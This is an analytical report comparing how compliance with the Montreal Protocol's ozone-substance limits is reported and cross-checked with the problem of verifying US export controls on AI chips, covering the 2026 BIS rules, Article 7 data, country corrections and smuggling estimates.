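# Ozone reporting and AI chip tracking: can AI chips be verified as ozone-depleting substances were?

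## What the two regimes set out to control

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, a 1987 treaty, limits how much of certain chemicals each country may make and use. US export controls on AI chips limit who outside the United States may receive the advanced processors used to train and run AI models. Both regimes cover manufactured products that can be counted, and both work only to the extent that someone can check compliance.

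States have more than three decades of experience checking compliance with the ozone treaty. The American chip controls began in October 2022, and several of the methods for checking them are still proposals. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) argue in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that these methods could later help states monitor international agreements on AI.

### Ozone-depleting substances and the Montreal Protocol

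Ozone is a form of oxygen, and a layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Ozone-depleting substances are industrial chemicals stable enough to reach that layer, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine or bromine atoms that destroy ozone. The best known are the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. Industry replaced many of them with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which destroy less ozone, and later with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy it but warm the climate. The Montreal Protocol now covers all three families.

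*Article 1* of the treaty, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), defines a controlled substance as a chemical on one of the treaty's lists, alone or in a mixture, unless it is already inside a manufactured product. Containers for transport or storage do not count as products, so CFC refrigerant in a cylinder is a controlled substance, but the same CFC inside a finished refrigerator is not.

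The ozone treaty's basic obligation is a yearly national limit. UNEP's *Article 2A* first required each party (a state, or the European Union, that has joined the treaty) to keep its consumption of CFCs, meaning production plus imports minus exports, at or below its 1986 level. Parties with CFC factories also had to hold production to the 1986 level, which they could exceed by up to ten per cent, but only to supply developing countries or to take over another party's output. The freeze was already in the 1987 text, which survives as UNEP's *Article 2*, and the parties later tightened it in steps.

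The adjusted schedule that UNEP publishes has a ceiling of 150 per cent of the 1986 level for July 1991 to December 1992. That period lasted eighteen months, so the yearly rate did not change. From 1993 the accounts ran by calendar year. Developed countries had to stop almost all CFC production and consumption by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

Each party sends its figures to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent office. UNEP's *Article 7* sets a deadline of nine months after the end of the year, and the yearly returns are known as Article 7 data.

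### AI chips and the US rules in late 2026

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications in parallel, which is most of the work of training or running an AI model. Manufacturers mount the chips in servers, and operators install thousands of them in data centres. US regulators rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

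The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issues the rules. The latest is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which means that it binds at once while the agency takes comments. It took effect on 19 November 2026. (Following an executive order, it has "Super Intelligence" where older rules had "artificial intelligence". The chips are the same.)

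The rules ban few exports outright. Instead, exporters must apply for a licence, so the strictness of the rules depends on how hard the licence is to get. The tightest control covers China and the other countries under a US arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5), as well as Macau. An exporter also needs a licence to supply any firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places, wherever the chips are going. BIS applies a presumption of refusal to most of these applications.

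The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened an exception on 15 January 2026. The bureau now reviews case by case the export of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200, from the United States to users in China or Macau. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay any American customer's order and that the buyer will screen the chips' remote users.

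Trade under the exception has been intermittent. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data centre chips from its Hopper line, which includes the H200, in its third quarter, and has since stopped shipping them.

The November rule widened the controls in two ways. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there, meaning that chips end up in a place or with a user that their export authorisation does not allow. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres in third countries, so BIS now requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that will supply such companies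 with a "significant" volume of it.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, counted across data centres that operate as a linked whole. About 570 chips rated at the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 would reach it, which is a small number for a modern data centre. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those run by online shops and social media companies, is exempt.

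The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing tiers but which BIS never enforced.

### Totals and destinations

The Montreal Protocol limits the total amount of ozone-depleting substances each country produces and consumes, while the chip rules limit where chips go and who uses them. This difference is most of the reason the Protocol is easier to verify.

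If a wholesaler trucks a hundred cylinders of CFC from a port to a repair firm across the country, the country's consumption for the year does not change, and no one has to report the trip to the Secretariat. If the wholesaler ships the cylinders abroad instead, one country's consumption falls and another's rises by the same amount. Honest counts at the factory gate and the border are therefore enough to work out each country's consumption. The treaty also lets one party transfer part of its permitted production to another, since their combined total stays the same.

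Suppose a hundred servers full of AI chips leave a warehouse in Malaysia for Shenzhen without a licence. The shipment breaks US law, but Nvidia's sales figures are still correct and no total has changed, including the number of chips in the world. To detect the shipment, someone would have to know where those particular servers should be and have a way of finding out where they are.

That is why proposals for chip enforcement keep returning to location. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats it as established that chips are being diverted to China and elsewhere, though nobody knows how many. Its proposals include making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after the chip has changed hands several times. The ozone regime does not require a comparable record.

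The two regimes overlap somewhat. The ozone regime also depends on tracking what crosses borders, because a cylinder that enters a country unrecorded makes that country's consumption look smaller than it is. And the January chip rule includes a limit on totals. An exporter's shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. BIS could check that with two numbers, but they cover only the sales that exporters declare. The Chinese figure omits chips that reach China through a reseller in a third country, and a chip that a front company buys in America for supposed domestic use, then smuggles out, would raise the ceiling.

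A refrigerant or propellant eventually escapes or breaks down. Some of it stays in old equipment for many years, but the treaty stops counting at the finished product, so each year's accounts can be closed. A chip keeps working for years, and its owner can resell it or move it into a larger cluster. Under the November rule, covered American chips also remain controlled after a manufacturer builds them into a foreign-made machine, through what Morrison Foerster describes as a "see-through" provision.

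The obligation continues after delivery. If a data centre in a third country lawfully receives its chips and a year later its operator signs up a Chinese customer above the threshold, the operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Knowing the location of every chip in the world would not reveal that an operator was serving such a customer without a licence, because the chips may not have moved. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat checks on location, users and uses as separate tasks.

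Escaped CFCs also end up in the atmosphere, where scientists in any country can measure them. Chips leave no such trace in a shared environment.

The two regimes also differ in who has agreed to them. Nearly every state has joined the Montreal Protocol, so the country that sells a chemical and the country that buys it usually both have to report. The chip controls are US law. The US government holds that "the law follows the goods", which makes foreign resellers liable, but their governments have not promised to report anything. Avellar and Grunewald think it may be impractical to trace chips through foreign companies without formal cooperation between governments, because investigators would need company records and perhaps access to the buildings. BIS relies on pressure instead, and in the November rule it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements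 and a lower standing in the export control system.

Chips ought to be easier to verify in one respect, because an inspector can read a serial number off each device and look it up. Consignments of the same CFC are interchangeable, and nobody can tell them apart once they are mixed in a tank. Serial numbers help only if there is a good record to check them against. BIS holds quantities and end users from licence applications and export filings, but as Avellar and Grunewald point out, these records total past shipments and do not show what is in a given building today.

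### What counts as verification

Verification means comparing a declaration with an independent check, meaning evidence about compliance that does not come from the party being checked. This definition is stricter than some in use. Avellar and Grunewald define verification as obtaining information that determines, with a high degree of confidence, whether someone has violated export controls, and they allow the exporting company to carry out some of the checks itself. An exporter that goes through its own invoices may well catch a dishonest customer, but this does not show that the exporter itself is honest. CSET's researchers also worry about conflicts of interest, and recommend that a certified outside party run any system for locating chips.

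The January rule provides for full verification of the chips' performance, but not of what happens to them in China. The exporter declares how powerful the chips are, and before they leave the United States, a testing laboratory with no financial stake in the deal measures a sample from the batch. If the measured performance is higher than declared, BIS can refuse the shipment. For what happens to the chips in China, the exporter supplies a list of remote users and a description of the buyer's screening, and BIS undertakes to confirm "relevant elements" by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

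In the ozone regime, governments make declarations every year. For chips, it is mostly the exporter who declares, at the time of sale, and the duty weakens quickly after that. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that it means to divert them, though they may not deliberately ignore the signs.

A second source for checking a party's declaration might be a trading partner's records, an instrument on a mountain top, an inspector or a signal from the chip itself. Its value depends on how hard it would be for that party to corrupt it.

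A check can catch cheating only if a false declaration produces a visible mismatch. Documents alone are a weak check, since a smuggler who can forge an invoice can usually forge the shipping papers to match.

The parties to the Protocol take up a breach together. For chips, BIS is responsible for acting on a mismatch. It can impose civil penalties on foreign firms by itself, but it needs the Justice Department, and usually an extradition, to put anyone on trial. BIS is also short of money and works with outdated technology. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald expect that even the full sum would not be enough.

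## How countries report ozone substances each year

Each government files an Article 7 return by 30 September, reporting the total amount of each controlled substance its country made, imported, exported and destroyed in the previous year. The Secretariat has no power under Article 7 to inspect factories or ports, so the system depends on what governments find out about their own companies.

### From the factory to the form

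Article 7 also lets each government decide how to collect the data. In many developing countries this is done by a national ozone unit, a small office usually in the environment ministry. In countries with chemical plants, officials start from the producers' own returns. In the many countries that only import, they use import licences, importers' declarations and customs records. *ODS Tracking* (Brack, Saunders and colleagues, 2006), a feasibility study requested by the parties, follows the figures from company data to government data to the Secretariat. A mistake in a company's return will reach the Secretariat unless an official catches it.

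HFCs are especially hard to count because they often come as blends. A cylinder of the refrigerant R-410A, for example, holds equal parts of HFC-32 and HFC-125. A government may report either the blend or its ingredients, and the Ozone Secretariat breaks the blends down into their ingredients. The Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries' phase-outs, collects its own yearly figures from the same governments. According to the Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025), Fund officials told the Committee, the group of ten governments that reviews compliance, that the two sets of figures are hard to reconcile because some countries list blends under trade names, only a few give the composition, and a few returns contained errors. Even if the figures matched, that would be weak evidence of their accuracy, because the same government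 supplies both.

Some governments have no reliable records on which to base their reports. Article 7 allows "the best possible estimates" for baseline years, the past years against which the treaty measures later cuts, but not for annual returns. Côte d'Ivoire faced this limit in May 2025, when it sent HFC figures for 2023 and marked them provisional. When it learned that the Committee would have to review the request, it withdrew the figures and waited for the results of a national survey.

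The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/12* contains the six current reporting forms, which cover imports, exports, production, destruction, trade with non-parties, and emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas formed as a by-product of making HCFC-22. Officials enter the amount of each chemical in plain tonnes. They don't subtract the deductions the treaty allows, because the Secretariat does that. They must enter a zero where there was nothing to report, since a blank could also mean that nobody checked. The Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (28 August 2026) lists eight countries that left blanks in their 2024 forms. All eight then confirmed that the blanks were zeros or sent new forms.

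Most of this detail never becomes public. Governments report a figure for each chemical, but the Secretariat's tables of national production and consumption combine the chemicals into groups, so CFC-11 and CFC-12 appear as one number. This protects commercial information, because in a country with a single producer, the tonnage of one chemical would reveal that company's output. It also prevents outsiders from comparing a country's CFC-11 figure with measurements of CFC-11 in the air. Article 7 requires plant-by-plant figures only for HFC-23, and even then governments must report only the emissions, not the amount generated.

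Chemical makers also pooled their own figures. In the 1970s the large Western and Japanese producers began sending their yearly output and sales to an independent accounting firm, which published totals and kept each company's return secret. An industry body, the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS), later sponsored the survey, which grew to cover the main CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs. Most producers in the Soviet Union, China and India did not take part, so the survey covered a shrinking share of world output as production moved to Asia. It was also a poor check on the companies that did take part, because they supplied the figures for the national returns too.

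### From tonnes to production and consumption

The Secretariat turns the forms into the two numbers that the treaty limits. Leaving aside a few special cases, it calculates them like this:

Production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount made for feedstock use at home − exports for feedstock use

Consumption = production + (imports − imports for feedstock use) − (exports − exports for feedstock use)

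Feedstock is a controlled substance that a factory uses up entirely in making another chemical. The treaty leaves it out of the limits because, in principle, none of it reaches the air. Destruction counts only if the operator uses a technology that the parties have approved. The Secretariat multiplies each tonnage by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage one tonne does to the ozone layer compared with a tonne of CFC-11. For HFCs, it uses global-warming potential instead.

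Suppose an invented country has one HCFC-22 plant and reports these figures for a year:

| | Tonnes | Of which feedstock |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 1,000 | 600 used at home |
| Destroyed | 50 | none |
| Imported | 80 | 30 |
| Exported | 250 | 100 |

The country's plant made 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, but its production under the reporting rules is 1,000 − 50 − 600 − 100 = 250 tonnes. Its consumption is 250 + (80 − 30) − (250 − 100) = 150 tonnes. HCFC-22 has an ozone-depleting potential of 0.055, so the Secretariat records the country's consumption as 150 × 0.055 = 8.25 weighted tonnes.

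If the plant sells 100 of its 600 tonnes of "feedstock" to a firm that fills air conditioners, true consumption is 250 tonnes but reported consumption is still 150. The chemical never crosses a border, so no other government has a record that could contradict the report. To catch the sale, someone would have to audit the plant and its customers or detect the gas in the air. False export figures are easier to catch because the supposed buyer's government also reports.

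The formulas can give negative results, because when a country destroys old stock, the Secretariat subtracts tonnes that the country made or imported in an earlier year. Belgium's calculated production of carbon tetrachloride in 2025 was minus 4,378 weighted tonnes. Recovered refrigerant that a firm cleans and resells does not count as production.

Countries deduct some uses separately. Methyl bromide, a fumigant, is exempt when exporters and quarantine officials use it to kill pests in traded goods. Small amounts of controlled substances are also exempt when chemical plants use them as process agents, which aid reactions. Only China, the European Union, Israel and the United States still report process agent uses.

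### The returns for 2024

By 28 August 2026, all of the treaty's 198 parties except Armenia had reported their figures for 2024. The Ozone Secretariat has reports from every country required to submit them for every year from 1986 to 2023, an unusually complete record for a treaty.

Only 170 parties met the reporting deadline for 2024, compared with 190 of 197 for 2017. The parties encourage one another to report by 30 June, and 74 did so. For 2025, 136 parties had reported with about a month left before the deadline.

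The record is this complete partly because the parties follow up with countries that don't report on time. In 2024 they declared eight countries in non-compliance for missing data, including Iceland and San Marino, which are unlikely to be trading CFCs. Seven of the eight had sent their data by July 2025, and Côte d'Ivoire has since done so too. After the late figures showed consumption within the limits, the Committee noted this "with appreciation" and closed the case.

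In their 2024 returns, fifteen parties reported making almost 596,000 tonnes of substances that the treaty has already phased out, apparently all legally. That included 353,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, 179,000 tonnes of CFCs and 47,000 tonnes of methyl chloroform. The producing countries used 93 per cent of the total as feedstock at home and exported another 4 per cent for the same purpose. Most of the rest was sent for destruction or used for quarantine fumigation.

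Countries used about 2.2 million tonnes of all controlled substances, including HCFCs and HFCs, as feedstock in 2024. If one per cent of that went missing, the loss would be 22,000 tonnes, more than the 18,000 tonnes that all countries together reported destroying that year, and it could not be detected from the annual reports alone.

### What happens when a country reports too much

The Secretariat compares each country's result with its limit and writes to any country that is over. Sometimes the excess is lawful, as with Japan's 7.9 weighted tonnes of carbon tetrachloride in 2025, which were for laboratory use that the treaty allows. If the country has no lawful explanation, the case goes to the Implementation Committee, which drafts a decision for the yearly Meeting of the Parties. The Committee's workload has grown since the 2016 Kigali Amendment brought HFCs into the treaty and most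 developing countries had to hold their HFC consumption at baseline from 2024. In 2025 the Committee needed a two-day meeting for the first time in a decade, and the Secretariat had to schedule two days for the next one as well.

Quite often, a country in excess replies that its figure was wrong. The August 2026 report lists eight cases left over from 2024, and five of them ended in a correction. Four of the five concerned HFCs, which the treaty counts in CO2-equivalent tonnes, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming:

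| Country | Limit for 2024 | First figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 39,432 | 94,318 | 35,728 |
| Mozambique | 655,255 | 1,184,182 | 652,110 |
| Namibia | 774,924 | 916,622 | 600,368 |
| Eritrea | 169,249 | 169,266 | 169,245 |

Uganda's recorded consumption fell by more than 60 per cent. Eritrea's went from 17 tonnes over its limit to 4 tonnes under it. The Ozone Secretariat explains these changes only by citing the decision that permits them.

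Most of the corrections in the table are probably genuine. The countries are small importers with sparse records, blends are easy to count twice, and a letter from the Secretariat prompts officials to recheck their files. But the letters go only to countries that report amounts above their limit. A country that forgot to count half its cylinders would report an amount below the limit and would not get a letter. The procedure therefore finds nearly all its errors in reports that made a country look worse than it was.

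Three of the eight cases were still open. Cabo Verde had reported nearly three times its limit and Guinea about 2 per cent over its own, and neither had yet explained the excess. The parties had earlier agreed to postpone judging the third case, Saint Lucia's.

Mali's case is larger and shows the full procedure. Mali reported HFC consumption of 1,773,126 CO2-equivalent tonnes for 2024 against a limit of 399,935. It indicated that the limit was wrong because it was based on incorrect figures for the baseline years, but it had not sent evidence. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/13*, from the 2025 meeting, the parties found Mali in non-compliance and gave it until 31 March 2026 to send either a documented request to change its baseline data or a plan for getting back under the limit. If it sent either one, they would keep treating it as a party in good standing and it would keep receiving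 aid. The parties dealt with five countries this way that year, including Mali, according to the Ozone Secretariat's agenda for the Committee's next meeting.

Mali chose to ask for a new baseline. It had originally reported 81,130 tonnes for 2020, 50,780 for 2021 and 106,988 for 2022. It now proposes revising these to 1,414,693, 1,079,923 and 1,026,175, nearly fifteen times as much in total. It reported 1,571,571 tonnes for 2025, almost four times its limit.

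Mali would still exceed its HFC limit under its proposed new figures. A developing country's HFC baseline is its average HFC consumption in the three baseline years plus 65 per cent of its older HCFC baseline. Under that formula, Mali's proposed figures would raise its limit to about 1.49 million tonnes, still 5 per cent below the consumption it reported for 2025 and well below its 2024 figure.

If Mali's new figures are right, its old ones left out more than nine-tenths of the HFCs it was consuming, and the mistake was found only when the limit began to bind. If the new figures are wrong, Mali is asking for a much looser limit than it should have. The Committee has to judge which is the case from the documents Mali supplies. The parties require more evidence for a change to baseline data because the baseline sets the limit for every later year.

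Some requests would lower a country's own limit. Belize, for example, asked to cut its 2021 figure from 1,137,903 tonnes to 112,035, and the Committee recommended that the parties agree.

Mali's request was still under consideration at the end of August 2026, and the Committee was due to meet again in Kigali on 30 and 31 October. The Meeting of the Parties, held there from 2 to 7 November, adopted 22 decisions, but the Ozone Secretariat's account of the main outcomes does not include one on Mali.

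The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, found that 14 of the 122 countries with enough data to compare were above their HFC baselines (EIA, 2025). Eight of the 14 already had an approved and funded plan for cutting HFCs.

### Why governments send the figures

The treaty gives governments several reasons to stay in the system and few reasons to fear the consequences of reporting themselves over the limit.

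Trade was the strongest pressure to join. The Protocol's amendments ban trade in controlled substances with states that have not accepted them, and since 1993 exporting countries have been unable to subtract sales to non-parties from their own consumption (for HFCs, this rule starts only in 2033). A country without its own factories needed refrigerant from countries inside the treaty, so staying out meant losing its suppliers. Almost every country is now among the 198 parties, and in July 2025 the Secretariat told the Committee that it had found no cases of trade with non-parties. The risk of losing trade encourages countries to join but does little to make their reported figures accurate.

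Developing countries also receive money through the Multilateral Fund. In November 2026 the parties agreed on US$695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing for the amendment's tenth anniversary, reports $174.5 million in approved funding for first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries.

The Fund uses the Secretariat's baseline data when it approves projects and decides how much to pay, so a country that sends no data has little to support a claim. But countries also have a reason to want a high baseline, since it means a looser limit and possibly a larger grant. Requests like Mali's would need scrutiny even if every government were honest.

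The procedure for handling non-compliance is mild. The parties can offer help, issue a caution or suspend a country's rights under the treaty, and they nearly always begin with help. Critics could fairly call this lenient, since Mali consumed four times its limit and stayed in good standing. But the only evidence against Mali was its own report, and heavy penalties make self-reported data less reliable. If the parties had cut off Mali's aid because of that report, the next government in the same position would have had every reason to report a smaller number.

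Reporting does not guarantee that the figures are accurate. The political scientist Sebastian Oberthür, who studied the reporting system in 2001, found no mechanism for reviewing the data's accuracy, but he judged the data good enough for making policy.

That judgement holds up well for small countries. Mali's entire reported HFC consumption for 2025 is about half a per cent of the total for the 104 developing countries that had reported by August. Even if its baseline were wrong by a factor of fifteen, the world trend would look the same. Most of the errors the Committee spends its time on are this size or smaller. Such errors hardly matter to a policymaker who wants to know whether global consumption is falling and which chemicals and regions need attention.

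How reliable the reports are depends on whether they are used to estimate the world total or to check one country's compliance, and on whether that country is a large producer. A few countries make nearly all the controlled substances, so a false report from one of them could change the world total. The Secretariat's calculations can reveal missing figures and breaches that governments have admitted, but not false figures that look plausible.

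The parties have long known about this. Brack and colleagues put the reliability of data first in their chapter on where monitoring can fail, and they looked to other treaties for models of independent verification. Twenty years later, at Kigali, the parties negotiated over better licensing systems, better data reporting and measures against illegal trade. They could not agree even on extra voluntary tools, and they will return to the subject in 2027.

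## Checking importers' figures against exporters'

The Ozone Secretariat can miss a false but plausible figure, but for trade there should be a second record. When a firm in one country sells refrigerant to a firm in another, one government records an export and the other an import, and the two figures should match. Statisticians call such pairs mirror data. In principle, the comparison works for anything customs officers count, including AI chips, and people often claim that it makes the ozone reports checkable.

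Officials and researchers have compared importers' and exporters' figures for ozone-depleting substances several times, and they have usually found large gaps. The gaps are much harder to interpret, because sloppy records and smuggling both cause them. Some smuggling also leaves no gap. These comparisons cover only what crosses a border, so they could not have exposed the CFC-11 that Chinese factories made and used illegally at home in the 2010s.

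### Why honest records disagree

Timing is the simplest cause of a gap between the two countries' figures. When a cargo leaves Shanghai in December and reaches Manila in January, China reports it in one year and the Philippines in the next. These shifts mostly cancel out over several years, so they cannot explain a gap that persists.

Transit also makes the figures harder to match. Under a 1992 rule, a country that chemicals merely pass through reports nothing, and the country of origin reports an export to the final destination. If a trader in the middle country imports the chemicals and then sells them abroad, that country reports the import and the export as separate trades.

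Suppose 100 tonnes of CFC-12 travel from China to Malaysia through Singapore. China's officials may record Singapore as the destination, because the buyer has its office there, while Malaysia's officials record China as the origin, because the labels on the cylinders are Chinese. Both count the 100 tonnes correctly, but China's reported export to Singapore has no matching import, and Malaysia's reported import from China has no matching export. The world totals still balance unless Singapore reports only its import or only its export.

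Singapore reported CFC consumption of only 6.6 weighted tonnes for 2004. In that year's customs data, Brack and colleagues found 2,008 tonnes of CFC-12 entering Singapore and 2,043 tonnes leaving, not counting trade with Indonesia.

Officials also put chemicals under the wrong heading. Customs services classify goods with an international system of codes that sorts many mixtures by use, so a fumigant containing methyl bromide may be classed as a pesticide. Until 2007, most HCFC refrigerant blends shared a catch-all code with unrelated chemicals. Pure substances are sometimes miscoded too. In a major CFC importer's data for 2004, "Arcton 22" and "Refrigerant 22", both names for HCFC-22, appeared under the code for CFC-12. If the exporting country had coded those cargoes correctly, its records would have shown HCFC exports where the importer's showed CFC imports.

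Exports are also easier to miss than imports, because customs services generally watch them less closely. In 2005, the Multilateral Fund's evaluators found that only three of the nine developing countries they examined had any system for licensing exports. Some recorded exports also have no matching import, because sellers sometimes record refrigerant for visiting ships as an export to get a tax concession, and no other country reports receiving it.

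### The first cross-check, in 2004

In October 2004, when the treaty was 17 years old, the Ozone Secretariat made the first comparison of total reported imports and exports. It added up all the imports and exports that the parties had reported for 1997 to 2002. In theory the two totals should have been equal, but imports came to 2.22 million tonnes and exports to 2.10 million, about 5 per cent less. For CFCs, exports were about 13 per cent lower than imports.

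| Substance | Imports, 1997–2002 (tonnes) | Exports, 1997–2002 (tonnes) | Exports compared with imports | Worst single year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 432,587 | 377,554 | −12.7% | −20.6% (1998) |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 432,519 | 375,448 | −13.2% | −29.5% (2002) |
| HCFCs | 984,984 | 997,534 | +1.3% | +8.7% (1997) |
| Methyl chloroform | 149,583 | 151,052 | +1.0% | +74.3% (2002) |
| Methyl bromide | 211,937 | 195,495 | −7.8% | −22.3% (2001) |
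| Halons | 6,742 | 4,714 | −30.1% | −62.5% (2001) |

The overall 5 per cent gap makes the data look more accurate than they are, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In 1998 total imports and exports agreed to within 0.1 per cent, but only because CFC exports were about 16,000 tonnes below imports while exports of carbon tetrachloride, HCFCs and methyl bromide were about 18,000 tonnes above. Methyl chloroform imports and exports nearly match over the six years as a whole but were far apart in the last year.

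In weighted tonnes, the overall gap was larger, at nearly 13 per cent. This is partly because CFCs, whose reported exports fell well short of reported imports, count for far more than HCFCs in a weighted total. The Secretariat also suspected that exporters and importers were reporting the same cargo as different chemicals. This could distort the weighted total considerably, as with the miscoded HCFC-22, because a tonne of HCFC-22 counts about 18 times as much when it is reported as CFC-12.

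The Secretariat mostly found that recorded imports exceeded recorded exports. The missing 5 per cent therefore does not fit smuggling in which goods are exported openly and hidden on arrival, which would make exports look larger than imports. Lax recording of exports would explain the gap, and so would dealers who evaded the exporting country's controls and then declared the goods normally on arrival. The Secretariat did not establish which it was, and Brack and colleagues wrote two years later that the reasons were unknown.

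They also cited what looks like a second warning. The treaty's technical advisers had noticed that reported world consumption of CFCs exceeded reported production every year from 1994 to 2002. In 1995 the difference was 27,000 weighted tonnes, about a tenth of the world total, yet prices were low and nobody reported a shortage. The advisers asked whether countries were overstating consumption or understating production.

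This is largely the same gap, because consumption is calculated as production plus imports minus exports. If reported imports exceed reported exports, world consumption will exceed world production by about the same amount. In 1997, reported imports of CFCs exceeded reported exports by 13,900 tonnes, and consumption exceeded production by 14,100 tonnes. Unreported exports alone could explain both differences, even if the production figures were correct.

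### What the country pairs showed

World totals cannot show where a problem lies. For that, someone has to compare particular countries, and UNEP's regional office for Asia did so using customs statistics. These are some of its results for CFCs, as Brack and colleagues reprinted them:

| Year | Exporter | Exports it recorded (tonnes) | Importer | Imports it recorded (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
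| 2004 | China | 1,529 | Indonesia | 248 |
| 2003 | China | 1,288 | Malaysia | 414 |
| 2003 | China | 622 | Philippines | 412 |
| 2001 | China | 308 | Thailand | 1,653 |
| 2001 | India | 3,472 | Thailand | 877 |
| 2004 | India | 561 | Philippines | 235 |
| 2004 | Singapore | 801 | Malaysia | 124 |

UNEP's office chose these cases to show the gaps, and the differences were generally smaller in other years. But the figures did not match in any year for any pair the office examined.

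The two Thai rows suggest that some of the gaps come from confusion about where a cargo started. Thailand recorded five times as much from China as China reported sending, but only a quarter of what India reported sending. Together, the two suppliers reported exporting 3,780 tonnes to Thailand, which recorded importing 2,530 tonnes from them. The combined gap is still large, but proportionally much smaller than the gap in either row.

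Indonesia is a better candidate for real smuggling because other evidence supports it. China recorded exports to many Indonesian companies when Indonesia had licensed only one importer. An Indonesian trader also told EIA's undercover investigators that his firm brought in about 1,800 tonnes of CFCs a year from China without passing through customs controls, which would have been 65 per cent of the country's declared consumption. He may have been boasting to a customer, but the direction of the gap fits his story.

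### Smuggling after the phase-out

After the 1996 deadline for CFCs in rich countries, many old refrigerators and car air conditioners there still needed refilling. Factories in developing countries were still making CFCs legally, and a black market developed that the treaty's drafters had not foreseen. Estimates from the mid-1990s put the illegal trade in ozone-depleting substances at up to 20,000 tonnes a year, worth $150 million to $300 million and equal to more than 12 per cent of world production.

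Smuggling into Europe and the United States declined towards the end of the decade as enforcement improved and demand fell. It then spread in developing countries, where the first CFC limits took effect in 1999. By 2006 Brack and colleagues estimated illegal trade at 10 to 20 per cent of legal trade, or 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes of CFCs a year.

That estimate has become a standard figure, but it is rough because it rests on a handful of local observations. Philippine officials thought that 15 to 20 per cent of the CFCs shipped to their country in 2002 had come in without permits. An industry source in India put smuggling there at about 900 tonnes over twelve months, around a fifth of national consumption. Seven Chinese dealers led undercover investigators to believe they were illegally exporting more than 8,000 tonnes a year between them. The study's text gives this as about 30 per cent of China's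 legal exports, but its footnote puts those exports at 7,364 tonnes, which would make the illegal trade larger than the legal one.

It is also unclear what the 10 to 20 per cent is a percentage of. The range of 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes is 10 to 20 per cent of world CFC production in 2004, which was 70,000 tonnes, but reported imports that year were only about 37,000 tonnes. The evidence suggests that smuggling was substantial, but we can't tell from it whether the true figure was 5,000 tonnes or 15,000.

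Better mirror data would still have missed some smuggling, because many smugglers lie in a way that keeps the paperwork consistent. In July 2003 Philippine officers opened two containers from Shanghai that the shipper had declared as HCFC-22, and found 28 tonnes of CFC-12 behind two layers of HCFC-22 cylinders. If Chinese customs had received the same description, both countries would have recorded the same wrong chemical and their figures would have agreed.

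### Licences, destinations and sources

The parties first tried to fix this with an amendment, agreed in 1997, that requires governments to license imports and exports of controlled substances. Traders need approval before moving the substances, which gives officials a record that does not depend on customs codes. Governments were slow to set up licensing. By the end of 2005, only 107 of the 137 parties that had ratified the amendment had a licensing system, though 37 others had set one up without ratifying. The parties also said in 1997 that licensing should allow importing and exporting countries to cross-check their information, but nine years later Brack and colleagues found that this almost never happened.

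A licence is a national document, so comparing two countries' records also requires each to name the other. Exporters had been supposed to name destinations since 1995, but their reports had many gaps. In 2005 the parties extended the requirement, in decision XVII/16, to exports and re-exports of every controlled substance, and asked the Secretariat to send the totals to the countries named as destinations.

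Importers have no matching duty. In 2012, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/12* added an annex to the reporting form where importing countries can name their suppliers, but completing it is voluntary and falls outside the Article 7 requirements. The Secretariat compiles the answers and shows them only to the exporting country concerned, if that country asks. The parties then invited one another to clear up any differences. In 2018, *Decision XXX/12* repeated the request, urging exporters to name destinations but only encouraging importers to name sources.

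The results for 2024 reflect that difference in wording. According to the Ozone Secretariat, exporting countries named the destination for 99 per cent of their exports by weight, and importing countries named the source for 72 per cent of their imports. In 2012, the shares were 72 and 31 per cent. The share of imports with a named source fell from 82 per cent in 2023 even though more countries filled in the annex in 2024, so some large importers must have left out more than before.

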